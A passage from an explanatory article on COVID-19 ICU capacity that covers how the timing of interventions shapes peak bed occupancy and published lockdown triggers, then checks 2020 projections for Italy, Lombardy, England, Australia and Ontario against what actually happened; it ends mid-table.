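The earlier measure keeps peak occupancy to about 100, half the limit. Case counts up to and including today's 400 are the same in both situations. A planner who projects from them will predict that beds run out on day 15, even though with the earlier measure they never do. Occupancy takes even longer to differ and is still identical on day 7.

A measure that slows growth without reversing it achieves much less. If it had cut r from 0.14 to 0.07 a week ago, the beds would fill on day 19 instead of day 15. Similarly, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a British modelling study, found that a package of intensive measures short of lockdown could delay the epidemic's peak by about seven weeks and halve deaths, but that the need for ICU beds could still exceed capacity at least fivefold for several weeks.

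### The last safe moment

If a measure began today, the region's occupancy would peak at 267 beds, 11 times the present 24. The ratio would be the same whenever the measure began, provided that growth had been steady until then. To keep the peak at 200, the region would therefore have had to act when about 18 beds (200/11) were in use. It passed that point two days ago, when 91% of the beds were still free. Each day of waiting raises the peak by another 15%.

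The growth rate before the measure has much more influence on this limit than the strength of the measure:

| Growth rate before the measure | Beds in use at the last safe moment if infections then level off | If they fall at r = −0.05 | If they stop completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 54 | 62 | 75 |
| 0.14 | 15 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.225 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

At r = 0.14, even a perfect measure would have to start while 86% of the beds were still free. The region's 95% range for r is 0.11 to 0.17, so the last safe moment to start could come anywhere from 31 occupied beds (at r = 0.11) down to 11 (at r = 0.17). With 24 patients in intensive care, a planner can't be sure whether it has passed.

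Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, measure a government's delay in generations, the steps from one infection to the next. If each infected person infects R others, waiting k generations leads to about R^k times as many infections.

In more elaborate models, the speed of an intervention also matters more than its strength. Runge and colleagues simulated an autumn wave in Chicago and found that moderate measures taken at once were less likely to end in a bed shortage than strong ones taken a week later. In one scenario with faster growth, delaying their strongest measures by a week raised the chance of a shortage from 37% to 97%. *Optimal COVID-19 lockdown strategies in an age-structured SEIR model of Northern Ireland* likewise found that the timeliness of a lockdown mattered more than its strength for hospital and ICU peaks.

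### When delays vary between patients

The example gives every patient the same delays, so admissions grow at their original rate until day 14, when their growth rate changes abruptly. In practice, some people reach intensive care a week after infection and others after three weeks. Pellis and colleagues estimated standard deviations of 2.8 days for the incubation period and 4.2 days for the time from symptoms to hospital in Britain. The total delay from infection to hospital averages ten days, with a standard deviation of about five days if the two periods are independent.

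Suppose the region's delay from infection to ICU admission varies in the same proportion, following a gamma distribution with a mean of 14 days and a standard deviation of seven, and that stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten days. Starting from the same 24 patients, a measure taken today now leads to a peak of about 160 occupied beds around day 25, and the region never runs out. The peak is lower because admissions start to fall sooner, beginning with patients who have short delays. Occupancy is only 3% below what constant growth would produce after one week, but 31% below it after two. The region can now wait until about 30 beds are occupied, rather than 18, and still avoid running out. Nearly all of this increase comes from the varied delay, since varied stays alone would raise the limit only to about 19.

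Assuming fixed delays therefore gives a cautious answer, but the extra margin is small. If the measure took two days longer than expected to work, the peak would again exceed 200. Some delay of this kind is likely because, as Pellis and colleagues note, people continue to infect others in their household even under a strict lockdown. Longer stays also reduce the margin. With fixed delays, doubling the stay to 20 days would lower the limit from 18 beds to 13.

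A measure that takes effect gradually over the next two weeks has roughly the same effect on case numbers as an equally strong one that takes effect suddenly a week from now. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) simulated the same reduction in transmission spread over one, seven and 14 days. Case numbers were similar as long as the three periods had the same midpoint.

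### Published triggers

Several research groups have calculated triggers, levels of hospital use at which a government should act. They differ mainly because the researchers assumed different growth:

| Place | Trigger | Capacity to protect | Spread before the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented region | 18 ICU patients | 200 ICU beds | Doubling every 5 days |
| France | 29–30 ICU patients per million people | 62 ICU beds per million | Doubling every 10 days |
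| Chicago | 206–310 ICU patients | 516 ICU beds | Reproduction number of 1.14 to 1.28 |
| Austin, Texas | 80 hospital admissions a day | 3,240 hospital beds | Transmission 40% below its original rate |

The French figures come from *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound* (Tran Kiem, Crépey and colleagues, 2021). They looked for the latest date on which a lockdown as effective as that of spring 2020 would keep peak ICU occupancy below a chosen level. Their main target, 62 beds per million, was 4,000 of France's 5,000 pre-pandemic ICU beds. France could wait until almost half of these were in use, whereas the invented region must act at 9%. Slower growth explains much of the difference, since at r = 0.07 the region could wait until 31%. The rest probably comes from varied delays in the French model and the strength of the lockdown, during which daily ICU admissions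 fell from 700 to 44 in about six weeks.

Tran Kiem and colleagues also compared different kinds of trigger. When they varied the share of hospital patients who need intensive care, the ICU trigger barely changed, but the equivalent trigger based on hospital admissions ranged from 19 to 30 per million a day. ICU triggers were more sensitive to the length of stay. When the average stay was cut from 17.6 to 11.6 days, France could wait until daily ICU admissions reached 4.5 per million instead of 3.2.

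A government gains little by delaying a lockdown it will need anyway. In the French model, a lockdown that began at 2.1 ICU admissions per million a day lasted 43 days, while one that began at 10 lasted 59 days because cases had further to fall.

Setting the trigger too low also causes harm, because it adds unnecessary days of lockdown. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), whose work informed Austin's planning, searched in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* for the trigger that would minimise days of lockdown without overfilling hospitals. Their best policy required 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021. An arbitrary trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals but added more than 150 days. The best trigger depended heavily on the assumption that high-risk people could cut their risk of infection by 95%. If they managed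 only 80%, it fell from 80 admissions a day to 30, and the lockdowns lasted about 350 days.

Some plans switch measures on and off repeatedly. The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020) illustrated one for Great Britain that closed schools and restricted contact when weekly ICU cases reached 100, then lifted these measures when weekly ICU cases fell to 50. In the simulation, the measures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

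How long a government can wait to intervene also depends on how many ICU beds other patients leave free. *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios* found that Italy could avoid a shortage with every lockdown trigger tested except the highest, which was half of ICU capacity. France and Germany had less time for a lockdown to work. The model assumed that other patients filled 48% of ICU beds in Italy, 87% in France and 79% in Germany. One estimate suggests that Italy's figure was closer to 80%, which would remove much of its advantage.

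A trigger based on patient numbers alone suits only one growth rate. In *On the timing of interventions to preserve hospital capacity*, the Belgian researchers Faes, Hens and Gilbert (2021) therefore combined the average number of daily hospital admissions over the past week with the growth in admissions over the past two weeks. For each combination, they projected ICU occupancy 14 days ahead and assigned a colour: green for fewer than 50 COVID-19 patients, yellow for up to 303 (the beds reserved in the lowest phase of the hospital plan), orange for up to 987, and red for more.

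Belgium entered the yellow zone twice in 2020. In late July the government tightened mask rules, the province of Antwerp imposed a curfew, and admissions fell in August. Admissions rose again in September, but no new measures followed until 9 October, when the country was already in the orange zone. It reached the red zone before a partial lockdown began on 2 November. Faes and colleagues caution that this sequence doesn't prove that early action made the difference. The summer outbreak was concentrated in Antwerp and Brussels and affected mainly younger people, so it may have been easier to stop.

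### Other reasons growth changes

People often become more careful before a government tells them to. In Chicago, Runge and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number was already falling before the stay-at-home order of 20 November 2020. Official measures may also slow transmission before the case counts show it, as in Australia in March 2020. In both situations, a projection based on recent growth gives too early a date.

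People can also become less cautious. Contreras and colleagues describe how adherence declines during long restrictions, and note that some people returned to their pre-pandemic level of contact after vaccination in 2021, which partly offset the vaccine's effect on transmission.

In a fast epidemic, immunity builds too late to move the crossing date. The patient who takes the region's 200th bed on day 15 will have caught the virus by tomorrow. If the region has three million people and 0.36% of infections lead to intensive care, as in the Netherlands, about 70,000 people will have been infected by then. That is just over 2% of the population, and their immunity would lower r by less than 0.01. Immunity matters more in slow epidemics. In the French model, without a lockdown, an epidemic with an initial reproduction number of 1.9 peaked at 593 ICU beds per million, and one with 1.4 peaked at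 113. The peak stayed within the target of 62 only when the initial number was below about 1.2.

Growth can also speed up without any change in the rules. Tran Kiem and colleagues list changes in the weather, spread to new areas, more transmissible variants, and contact tracers who can no longer keep up. A faster-growing variant raises the overall growth rate even if each variant grows at a constant rate. Suppose 95% of cases belong to an old variant growing at 0.07 per day and 5% to a new one growing at 0.14. Total cases grow at 0.074 per day today, but after six weeks the new variant accounts for half of them and the total grows at 0.105. A projection that holds today's rate constant will therefore give a date that is too late.

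Relaxing restrictions has the same delay as imposing them. Belgium reopened schools in mid-November 2020 and shops on 1 December, and growth in hospital admissions picked up about two weeks later. If the invented region returned to r = 0.14 after a lockdown, infections would multiply sevenfold in the 14 days before the first of the extra patients entered intensive care, and occupancy could still be falling throughout that time.

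### Estimating when growth changed

To use the right growth rate, a planner needs to know when it last changed. Dehning and colleagues estimated such change points for Germany in spring 2020. In their model, infected people infect others at a spreading rate and stop being infectious at a recovery rate. Early in an epidemic, the growth rate is the spreading rate minus the recovery rate. The model let the spreading rate change up to three times. They used Bayesian inference to estimate the date, size and duration of each change, along with the delay from infection to report. This method starts from a plausible range for each value and narrows it with data, in this case the daily case counts up to 21 April.

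In Germany, growth in active infections fell from 30% a day to 12% around 7 March, to 2% around 16 March, and to −3% around 24 March. These dates match the cancellation of large events, the closure of schools and many shops, and a ban on most contact outside the home. The estimated delay from infection to report was 11.4 days. The researchers concluded that the country had needed all three steps to stop exponential growth.

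The estimated dates match those of the measures partly because the starting ranges were centred on them (9, 16 and 23 March) and allowed only a day or so of leeway for the last two. Wider ranges gave similar results. The case for a third change was weak. The model with three changes predicted data left out of the fit better than the model with two, but by less than one standard error.

Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021) concluded instead, in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, that infections stopped growing between 9 and 13 March, before schools closed and well before the contact ban, and fell faster from about 27 March. They estimated each patient's likely date of infection from the date symptoms began, where known, then fitted a line with several bends to the logarithm of daily infections. They link the end of growth to the first limits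 on large events, the chancellor's appeal for distancing, news from Italy and a voluntary move to working from home.

Two careful analyses of the same epidemic, both with weeks of hindsight, put the end of growth about two weeks apart. Küchenhoff and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reporting. Dehning and colleagues assumed a constant delay before cases were reported, but the delay between symptoms and report changed during the outbreak. Symptom dates are better evidence of when infections stopped growing, although Küchenhoff and colleagues had to estimate them for 28% of German cases. The share of infections that testing found may also have halved between early March and mid-April, which would make infections appear to stop growing sooner than they did. Küchenhoff and colleagues think this explains only part of the pattern.

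A single date for the whole population can also mislead hospital planners. Infections among Germans aged 80 or over did not start falling until about 25 March, about two weeks later than total infections. Küchenhoff and colleagues suggest that the virus reached this group later, and that closing schools and shops had less effect on outbreaks in care homes.

### Why a change is recognised late

Even after a change has reached the case counts, planners need several more days to distinguish it from chance. A sudden measure can also produce a false signal. In the model used by Dehning and colleagues, halving the spreading rate halves new infections at once, because each infected person infects half as many others. If the spreading rate still exceeds the recovery rate, the number of infected people keeps rising and new infections soon climb again. A planner who sees a week of falling cases might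 conclude that the epidemic has passed its peak when it has only slowed. The invented region's infections turn without such a drop, which is another reason its peak of 267 beds is on the high side.

A return to growth is harder to recognise than a slowdown. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, assuming every case was reported immediately. They measured the lag between the day of a change as indicated by the complete data and the day it became apparent from the data so far. This lag was at least five to ten times longer for a return to growth than for a decline. Governments usually impose measures when cases are numerous, so a fall stands out from random variation, but growth tends to resume when cases are few and a handful of extra infections could be chance.

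Regional totals can hide the change for longer. Suppose a region has 100 cases a day, of which 90 are in districts where cases are falling at r = −0.05 and ten are in a district where they are growing at 0.14. The total falls for six days, to about 90, then starts to rise and reaches 116 after two weeks. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* shows that an average reproduction number near 1, which officials usually interpret as stability, can hide early signs of resurgence in this way.

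Better statistical methods can't remove a delay that comes from having few cases. Parag and Donnelly recommend investing in more varied data, such as measurements of virus in wastewater. They also argue that governments may often be justified in responding to a suspected resurgence before it is certain, even though this will lead to some false alarms.

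## Dated projections compared with what happened in Italy, England, Australia and Ontario

In March 2020, researchers in Italy, England and Australia projected when COVID-19 patients would fill the intensive-care beds, and advisers in Ontario made similar projections the following winter. Their dates and numbers were specific enough to check. Most were explicitly conditional on recent growth continuing, so a missed date doesn't by itself mean the calculation was faulty. Comparing each projection's growth rate, number of beds and ICU fraction with the actual values helps explain each miss.

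### Italy: 2,600 beds full by 14 March

In the second week of March 2020, two Italian researchers projected when Italy's ICU beds would run out. They fitted an exponential curve to the number of people currently infected, which the authorities had published daily since 21 February, and got r = 0.225, a doubling time of about three days. The same rate fitted the number of ICU patients up to 8 March. Italy had about 5,200 ICU beds, and the researchers assumed that COVID-19 patients could use half of them, or 2,600. If growth continued at this rate, those beds would be full by 14 March.

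The Ministero della Salute (2020) bulletins record 1,518 ICU patients on 14 March, 58% of the projected number. Occupancy passed 2,600 on 20 March, six days later than projected. Blitz Quotidiano's news report *Coronavirus, bollettino 20 marzo* gives an increase of 157 patients that day, so the count on 19 March was 2,498.

| Date in 2020 | ICU patients in Italy | Growth rate since the previous row |
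|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 229 | |
| 11 March | 1,028 | 0.19 |
| 14 March | 1,518 | 0.13 |
| 18 March | 2,257 | 0.10 |
| 20 March | 2,655 | 0.08 |
| 27 March | 3,732 | 0.05 |
| 3 April | 4,068 | 0.01 |

The arithmetic was correct. From the 229 patients the Ministero della Salute counted on 3 March, growth at r = 0.225 reaches 2,600 in 10.8 days, on 14 March. But growth was already slowing when the researchers made their projection. The error was only six days because the projection covered a short period. If the curve had continued to 3 April, it would have reached about 234,000 patients, while the actual number was 4,068.

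Davide Manca, a professor of engineering in Milan, analysed the daily counts for a report published by ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care. He found that the daily increase in ICU patients peaked on 11 March in Lombardy (day 19 of the outbreak) and on 14 March in Italy as a whole (day 22), the date when the beds had been projected to fill. Earlier local closures, people's own caution and full units in Lombardy are more likely causes of the slowdown than the national lockdown of 9 March. A measure takes about two weeks to change ICU admissions, so the lockdown came too late to explain it.

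The researchers' capacity figure was also uncertain. *Testing and isolation to prevent overloaded healthcare facilities and reduce death rates*, a later model of deaths from bed shortages, likewise assumes that other patients filled half of Italy's ICU beds. If they filled 80%, only 1,040 beds were free, and COVID-19 patients reached that number on about 11 March, three days before the projected date. Hospitals avoided a national shortage at that point by postponing other treatment and opening more beds.

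The same researchers also estimated that Italy would need about 4,000 ICU beds at the peak, roughly four weeks after 11 March. This estimate was close because two large errors cancelled out. Medical Xpress (2020) reports a peak of 4,068 on 3 April, only a few days earlier than expected.

At the end of February, the Chinese province of Hubei, which has a slightly smaller population than Italy, had about 38,000 infected patients and almost no new cases. The researchers assumed that Italy's active infections would peak at a similar level and that about 10% of those patients would be in intensive care, as in early March. According to the Ministero della Salute, Italy reached 37,860 active infections on 20 March, but only 7% of them were in intensive care, and a week later it had 66,414, far above the Hubei figure, with 5.6% in intensive care.

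Occupancy climbed from about 1,000 to its peak in 23 days, then took 38 days to fall below 1,000 again, on 11 May. The date of the peak would therefore have been little help to a planner who needed to know when surgery could resume.

### Lombardy: 869 or 14,542 admissions

Lombardy, the region around Milan, had the worst of the early Italian outbreak. *Critical Care Utilization for the COVID-19 Outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi, 2020), by three intensive-care doctors working there, gave two forecasts for 20 March. Both used data up to 7 March, by which time the region's ICUs had admitted 556 patients with COVID-19.

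A straight line rising by 36.5 patients a day projected 869 admissions by 20 March (95% range 744 to 995). An exponential curve with r = 0.246 projected 14,542 (8,856 to 23,879). Both forecasts used the same data, but they differed by a factor of 17 after 13 days.

The actual number was between the linear and exponential forecasts, and outside the ranges of both. *Characteristics, outcomes of COVID-19 patients admitted to ICUs in Italy* (Mathias, 2020) summarises a series of 1,591 patients admitted to Lombardy's ICUs by 18 March, an average of 94 new patients a day since 7 March. At that pace, the total would have been about 1,780 by 20 March, twice the linear forecast and an eighth of the exponential one.

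The linear forecast was too low from the start, because a straight line fitted to an accelerating count passes below the most recent points. Working back from 869 at 36.5 a day gives about 395 admissions on 7 March, when the region already had 556. The exponential curve matched the acceleration, but its forecast depended on that acceleration lasting, and the total grew at an average rate of only about 0.10 between 7 and 18 March.

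It isn't entirely clear whether the doctors were forecasting occupied beds or admissions, because the online supplement by Grasselli and colleagues describes the same models both ways. Lombardy had 879 ICU patients on 17 March, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. Either way, then, occupancy had passed the linear forecast three days early and was far below the exponential one.

Some patients in Lombardy probably needed intensive care without getting it, but not enough to make the exponential forecast correct. Molinari and colleagues count 11,262 hospitalised COVID-19 patients in Lombardy in late March, including 1,236 in intensive care. Even if all of them had needed an ICU bed, the total would have been below the forecast of 14,542.

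The exponential forecast could have been checked against case numbers. Grasselli and colleagues report that the 556 admissions equalled 16% of Lombardy's 3,420 confirmed cases. At that ratio, the forecast of 14,542 admissions by 20 March implied about 90,000 cases in the region, a 26-fold increase in 13 days. All of Italy had recorded 47,021 by then.

The doctors called their projections hypothetical and used them to argue for stronger containment, warning that any substantial increase would overwhelm the region's ICUs. They were right about the ICUs, since even the actual rise, which was far below the exponential curve, took more beds than Lombardy had before the outbreak.

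### How Lombardy found more beds

Before the outbreak, Lombardy had about 720 ICU beds, mostly full in winter. Within 48 hours of forming an emergency network, its hospitals had set aside 130 beds for COVID-19 patients. These beds were in 15 hub hospitals chosen for their experience with infectious disease or advanced breathing support. Hospitals cancelled non-urgent procedures and staffed another 200 beds over the next ten days. By 7 March, 55 hospitals had reserved 482 beds for COVID-19 patients, of which 359 were occupied.

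Hospitals had converted some of the 482 beds from ordinary intensive care, so not all were new. According to Tonetti and colleagues, the region's total grew by 300 beds, from 725 to 1,025, by 8 March. Hospitals equipped operating theatres, recovery rooms and coronary units as ICUs. They also concentrated heart surgery and neurosurgery in a few hospitals without COVID-19 patients. From 8 March, a national office began transferring patients without COVID-19 to other regions.

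At r = 0.246, the number of patients would have grown from 359 on 7 March to fill the 482 reserved beds in little more than a day and 1,400 beds by 13 March. Actual growth was much slower, but hospitals still needed an average of 52 more beds for COVID-19 patients each day until 17 March.

*Impact of the First Phase of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Acquisition*, a study of hospital purchasing, reports that Lombardy had 861 ICU beds before the pandemic and 1,400 at the April peak. The figure of 861 probably includes the first emergency beds, since Grosso, Presanis and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing hospital burden of COVID-19 during the first wave in Regione Lombardia*, say that the region had about 720 beds and immediately raised the number to 861. Measured from 720, capacity nearly doubled in six weeks.

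COVID-19 patients used almost all of Lombardy's intensive-care capacity. Manca's daily bulletin, *PANDEMIA COVID-19* (2020), lists 1,381 of them in the region's ICUs on 3 April. If that count and the capacity figure cover the same beds, only 19 beds remained for everyone else in a region of ten million people.

Grosso and colleagues followed 40,550 hospital patients through this period. Of these, 9.2% entered intensive care, and half of those stayed at least 11 days. The chance of moving from an ordinary ward to intensive care fell from 14.3% for patients admitted in February to 2.6% for those admitted in June. Patients in the smallest hospitals had less than half the odds of entering intensive care that patients in the largest had, but most of the smallest hospitals had no ICU beds, so an ICU fraction estimated from such data partly reflects bed availability.

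### England: from five overfull regions to two

On 23 March 2020, the day Britain's first lockdown began, Deasy, Rocheteau and colleagues published *Forecasting Ultra-early Intensive Care Strain from COVID-19 in England* (2020), with 14-day projections for each of the seven regions of the National Health Service (NHS). They projected that if growth continued, five regions would have more critically ill COVID-19 patients than ICU beds within two weeks. Their university, Cambridge, repeated this result in a press release and described London as at particular risk.

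The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of ten days of new cases in each region. Regional counts were available only from 13 March, so they estimated earlier counts by dividing the national count according to each region's later share. They adjusted early data on severity for age and sex, which gave ICU fractions from 1.7% in London to 2.9% in the South West. They assumed that patients entered intensive care about ten days after diagnosis and stayed for about eight. They then used a Monte Carlo simulation with 100 runs to estimate a range for occupancy.

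The case forecasts were implausibly high. Even at the lower end of the uncertainty range, every region was forecast to have more than 1,000 new cases a day within a week, or at least 7,000 a day across England, but British laboratories could process only about 5,000 tests a day on 23 March. The ten-day window included 13 March, when Britain stopped testing people with mild symptoms, so the counts before and after that date weren't comparable.

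Six days later, Deasy and colleagues replaced the abstract. They removed the claim about five regions and wrote instead that case numbers would be "comparable to current ICU bed numbers within weeks". They also warned that the increase in cases might not represent a true spread of disease.

In the version of 7 April, Deasy and colleagues projected that COVID-19 patients would equal nearly 100% of normal ICU beds in London and the Midlands within 14 days, but only about 20% in the South East and South West. They had made two important changes to the method, fitting growth to cumulative cases instead of daily ones and cutting the average delay from diagnosis to ICU admission from ten days to two.

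The shorter delay was an improvement because Britain was testing mainly hospital patients, many of whom were already close to needing intensive care, and some were diagnosed only after entering it. The switch to cumulative cases was a change for the worse, since running totals can hide a slowdown.

On its own, the shorter delay would have raised the projections. At r = 0.2, moving every admission eight days earlier multiplies occupancy by about five. The results still became less alarming, so the projected number of cases must have fallen by a larger factor. The original error therefore most likely came from the fitted growth in cases.

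The 7 April version doesn't give the date on which its 14-day projection ends. Its most recent web reference is from 20 March, which suggests that the projection started in March, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast for late April. But because this version is dated 7 April, it would be too generous to treat it as a forecast made before anyone knew how April had begun.

In the conference poster *Rapid Design and Implementation of a Data-Driven Forecast of ICU Strain*, Rocheteau, Deasy and colleagues say they accurately predicted London's need for extra capacity from the end of March. London did need it, but the government's Chief Medical Officer had already warned on 18 March that the city's normal capacity would be full in 15 days (2 April). English ICUs also normally run at more than 80% of capacity, so even the 20% projected for the South West would have left almost no beds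 free.

The projection that five regions would exceed their ICU capacity was almost certainly wrong. The seven regions had 4,127 ICU beds in total, and the number of COVID-19 patients in beds with ventilators peaked at just under 3,000 in mid-April. If London and any four other regions had exceeded their normal capacity, they would have had at least 2,804 of those patients, leaving fewer than 200 for the other two regions. The lockdown can explain only a small part of the error, because most people who entered intensive care by 6 April had caught the virus before the lockdown began.

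Deasy and colleagues warned that some hospitals would fill before their region did, and cited a London hospital whose critical-care unit had already been overwhelmed by about 20 March. Almost a third of England's hospitals filled all their ventilator beds, including those they had added, at some point in the first wave.

### Australia: full in April

Australian researchers published several dates in March 2020, when confirmed cases were doubling every three to four days. All of them fell in April:

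| Projection | Growth | ICU fraction | Beds full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meares and Jones | 20% a day | 5% | About 5 April |
| Grattan Institute | Doubling every 3 days | 2.2% | 11 April |
| Grattan Institute | Doubling every 4 days | 2.2% | 18 April |
| Higgie and Khan | Similar to Grattan's | 5% | Slightly earlier than Grattan's dates |

Meares and Jones gave the date in an early version of their article but not in the final version, from May. The Grattan Institute, a policy research organisation, published its own dates and mentioned those of Higgie and Khan. It added that beds would last another week if cases doubled every five days. All three of its dates fit seven doublings from about 21 March, so it assumed that patients needed less than 1% of capacity at the start.

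Australia did not run out of intensive-care beds. The Grattan Institute had expected them to fill soon after the country reached 12,000 new cases in a single day, but *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* (Price, Shearer and colleagues, 2020) reports only 6,808 cases in total by 1 May. Applying the paper's ICU fractions for each age group to all of those cases gives about 130 ICU admissions in total. According to official counts, the number of patients in intensive care peaked at around 100 in early April, about 4% of the country's intensive-care beds.

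#### Measures already in force

Australia had begun to act before these projections appeared. It restricted arrivals from China on 1 February and from Iran, South Korea and Italy in the first half of March. From 15 March everyone arriving from abroad had to quarantine at home, and from 16 March the government introduced distancing rules. On 19 March it closed the border to people who weren't citizens or residents. The Grattan Institute noted that the latest measures would take time to slow the growth in cases, but it calculated its dates without allowing for any slowdown.

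Price and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number for local spread had probably fallen below 1 in every state they analysed by early to mid-March. If so, local transmission was already shrinking when researchers projected three or four more weeks of doubling. The estimated date depends on how many people the imported cases infected, and it was later when Price and colleagues assumed that quarantined travellers infected fewer people.

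#### Imported cases

Australia's growth rate was misleading mainly because most of the cases in early and mid-March were connected to travellers returning from abroad. In New South Wales and Victoria, the two states with substantial local spread, the reproduction number started only slightly above 1, compared with 1.5 to 2 in many western European countries. Local spread that slow would not have doubled cases in three or four days. The rapid rise largely reflected epidemics elsewhere and the number of people flying home, so it could not continue once they stopped arriving.

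A few weeks after its first article, the Grattan Institute reported that cases were growing by about 4% a day and that ICU beds no longer limited Australia's response. The 4% must refer to cumulative cases, since the institute also reported that daily new cases had stopped rising. It attributed the improvement mainly to fewer infections from abroad. New local cases had been fairly flat for about a week.

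A planner could have seen some of this in March by fitting imported and local cases separately. The separate fits would have shown that the national doubling time gave little information about the local outbreaks in Sydney and Melbourne, but would not have justified ignoring those outbreaks.

#### The ICU fraction and the formula

The share of cases needing intensive care affected the projected dates less than the growth rate did. The Grattan Institute calculated its figure of 2.2% from British estimates for each age group, assuming that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus. Price and colleagues' Australian data imply about 1.9%, though 58% of the case records didn't say whether the patient had entered intensive care. Only 3% of confirmed cases were aged 80 or over, and more than a fifth were between 19 and 29.

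With cases growing 20% a day, lowering Meares and Jones's ICU fraction from 5% to 1.9% would have delayed the date they projected for beds running out by about five days. They tested other fractions themselves in a scenario that began at 100 cases. The beds lasted beyond day 30 with a fraction of 2.5% and ran out by day 26 with 10%.

The formula also overestimated the number of patients, because it applied Little's law to growing admissions and left out any delay between diagnosis and intensive care. At 20% daily growth, daily admissions should be multiplied by 4.6 days for a ten-day stay. Using that multiplier and adding a seven-day delay would have reduced the number of occupied beds almost eightfold and made the projected date 11 days later. But counting every ICU bed as available may have made the date almost nine days too late, so the errors largely cancelled out.

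Correcting all these inputs would still have produced a date in April, because cases growing at a constant rate quickly fill any number of beds. The Grattan Institute wrote that "the only thing that matters right now is the rate of growth".

#### A forecast that held

Price and colleagues made their own forecast for 14 to 28 April. They estimated how the reproduction number had changed in each state up to 5 April, counting imported cases as a source of infection but not as a result of local spread. They then held that number constant and simulated new cases, assuming that tests detected 80% of people with symptoms. They converted cases into beds using Australian data on admissions by age and an average ICU stay of 14 days, based on Chinese patients.

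Australia's ICU occupancy remained well below 1,100 beds, half of national capacity, as forecast. Any method that recognised the decline in cases would have predicted this, because Australia recorded only 308 new cases between 14 April and 1 May, which at an ICU fraction of 1.9% means about six admissions. Earlier planning models had estimated a worst-case peak of 35,000 ICU beds around May.

### Ontario: short-term statements and worst cases

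Ontario's epidemic was growing much more slowly when scientists advising the Canadian province presented their projections on 12 November 2020. The *Update on COVID-19 Projections* from the Science Advisory and Modelling Consensus Tables used several scenarios instead of one growth rate. In some scenarios cases grew by 1%, 3% or 5% a day, and in others they followed the paths cases had taken in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom after those countries reached a similar level of infection.

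The update projected that COVID-19 patients would occupy more than 150 intensive-care beds within two weeks in every scenario, and more than 400 within six weeks in the worst ones. Ontario expected hospitals to have difficulty keeping up other care at 150 COVID-19 patients, before intensive-care beds ran out.

Differences in daily growth matter much more over six weeks than over two:

| Daily growth in cases | Doubling time | Multiplication over 2 weeks | Multiplication over 6 weeks |
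|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 days | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 3% | 23 days | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 5% | 14 days | 2.0 times | 7.8 times |

Recent data supported the middle of this range. The number of COVID-19 patients in ordinary hospital beds or intensive care had risen by 61% in three weeks and 167% in six, which is about 2.3% a day over both periods. More testing could not explain the growth, since the share of tests that were positive had doubled in four weeks, from 1.8% to 3.7%.

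The projection that Ontario would have more than 150 COVID-19 patients in intensive care within two weeks proved correct. The number rose from about 100 on 12 November to just over 150 on 23 November. Growth of 1% a day from 100 would have given only about 115 after two weeks. The projection passed 150 even in the slowest scenario, probably because it included people who had already tested positive but had not yet become seriously ill.

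The worst case did not occur. Six weeks later, on 24 December, about 280 patients were in intensive care. The number had grown by an average of 2.5% a day, which was within the range of the scenarios but well below the 5% in the worst ones.

On 21 December, Ontario's modellers similarly projected that intensive-care occupancy would exceed 300 beds within ten days and, in the worst case, 1,500 by mid-January. About 265 patients were in intensive care that day, so growth of 1.2% a day was enough to make the ten-day projection true. Occupancy was close to 340 on 31 December.

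To reach 1,500 by mid-January, the number of intensive-care patients in Ontario would have had to grow by about 7% a day for more than three weeks. It grew by less than 2% a day, to around 400. The province closed many businesses on 26 December, but this can't account for most of the gap. Patients who entered intensive care before about 9 January had generally caught the virus before the closures, and their number was already growing far more slowly than the worst case assumed.

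In spring 2021, a more transmissible variant spread, hospitals postponed non-urgent surgery again, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care climbed to about 900 at the start of May. That was more than double the January peak but well below the worst case of 1,500. The high winter projections were therefore a poor guide to timing, although hospitals did need to prepare for many more than 400 patients.

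### Where patients did outnumber beds

Several of these projections overstated demand, but hospitals in some of the same places still ran out of normal capacity. Ritter and colleagues report that the number of ICU patients with COVID-19 in Lombardy rose from 19 on 24 February 2020 to 1,381 on 3 April, nearly twice the number of ICU beds the region had before the outbreak. Molinari and colleagues describe hospitals that were short of ventilators, oxygen, drugs and protective equipment in late March.

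Madrid also came close to the limit of its expanded capacity. Ritter and colleagues report that the number of ICU patients with COVID-19 rose from 53 on 3 March to 1,528 on 1 April, and that the region had about 1,620 beds after tripling its capacity. In both regions, patients outnumbered the original beds before the lockdowns could have much effect, and some people who needed intensive care did not receive it.

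The extra beds also affect how accurate the projections look in hindsight. Italy's 4,068 patients would have fitted into its 5,200 pre-pandemic beds only if hospitals had moved nearly everyone else out and spread COVID-19 patients evenly across the country. A third of these patients were in Lombardy. Comparing the national peak with national capacity would make the projection for Italy look like a false alarm, even though Lombardy, the worst-affected region, had almost no beds left.

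The table compares the main projections. Growth rates marked r are continuous, and the others are daily percentages or doubling times.

| Projection | Growth assumed | Capacity or threshold | Projected | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, date | r = 0.225 | 2,600 beds | Full by 14 March 2020 | Passed on 20 March | Growth was already slowing |
| Italy, peak | Same course as Hubei | 5,200 beds in total | About 4,000 patients in about four weeks | 4,068 on 3 April | Too few infections and too high an ICU share, which cancelled out |
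| Lombardy, linear (Grasselli and colleagues) | 36.5 patients a day | 720 beds before the outbreak | 869 admissions by 20 March | About 1,780 | Straight line fitted to an accelerating count |
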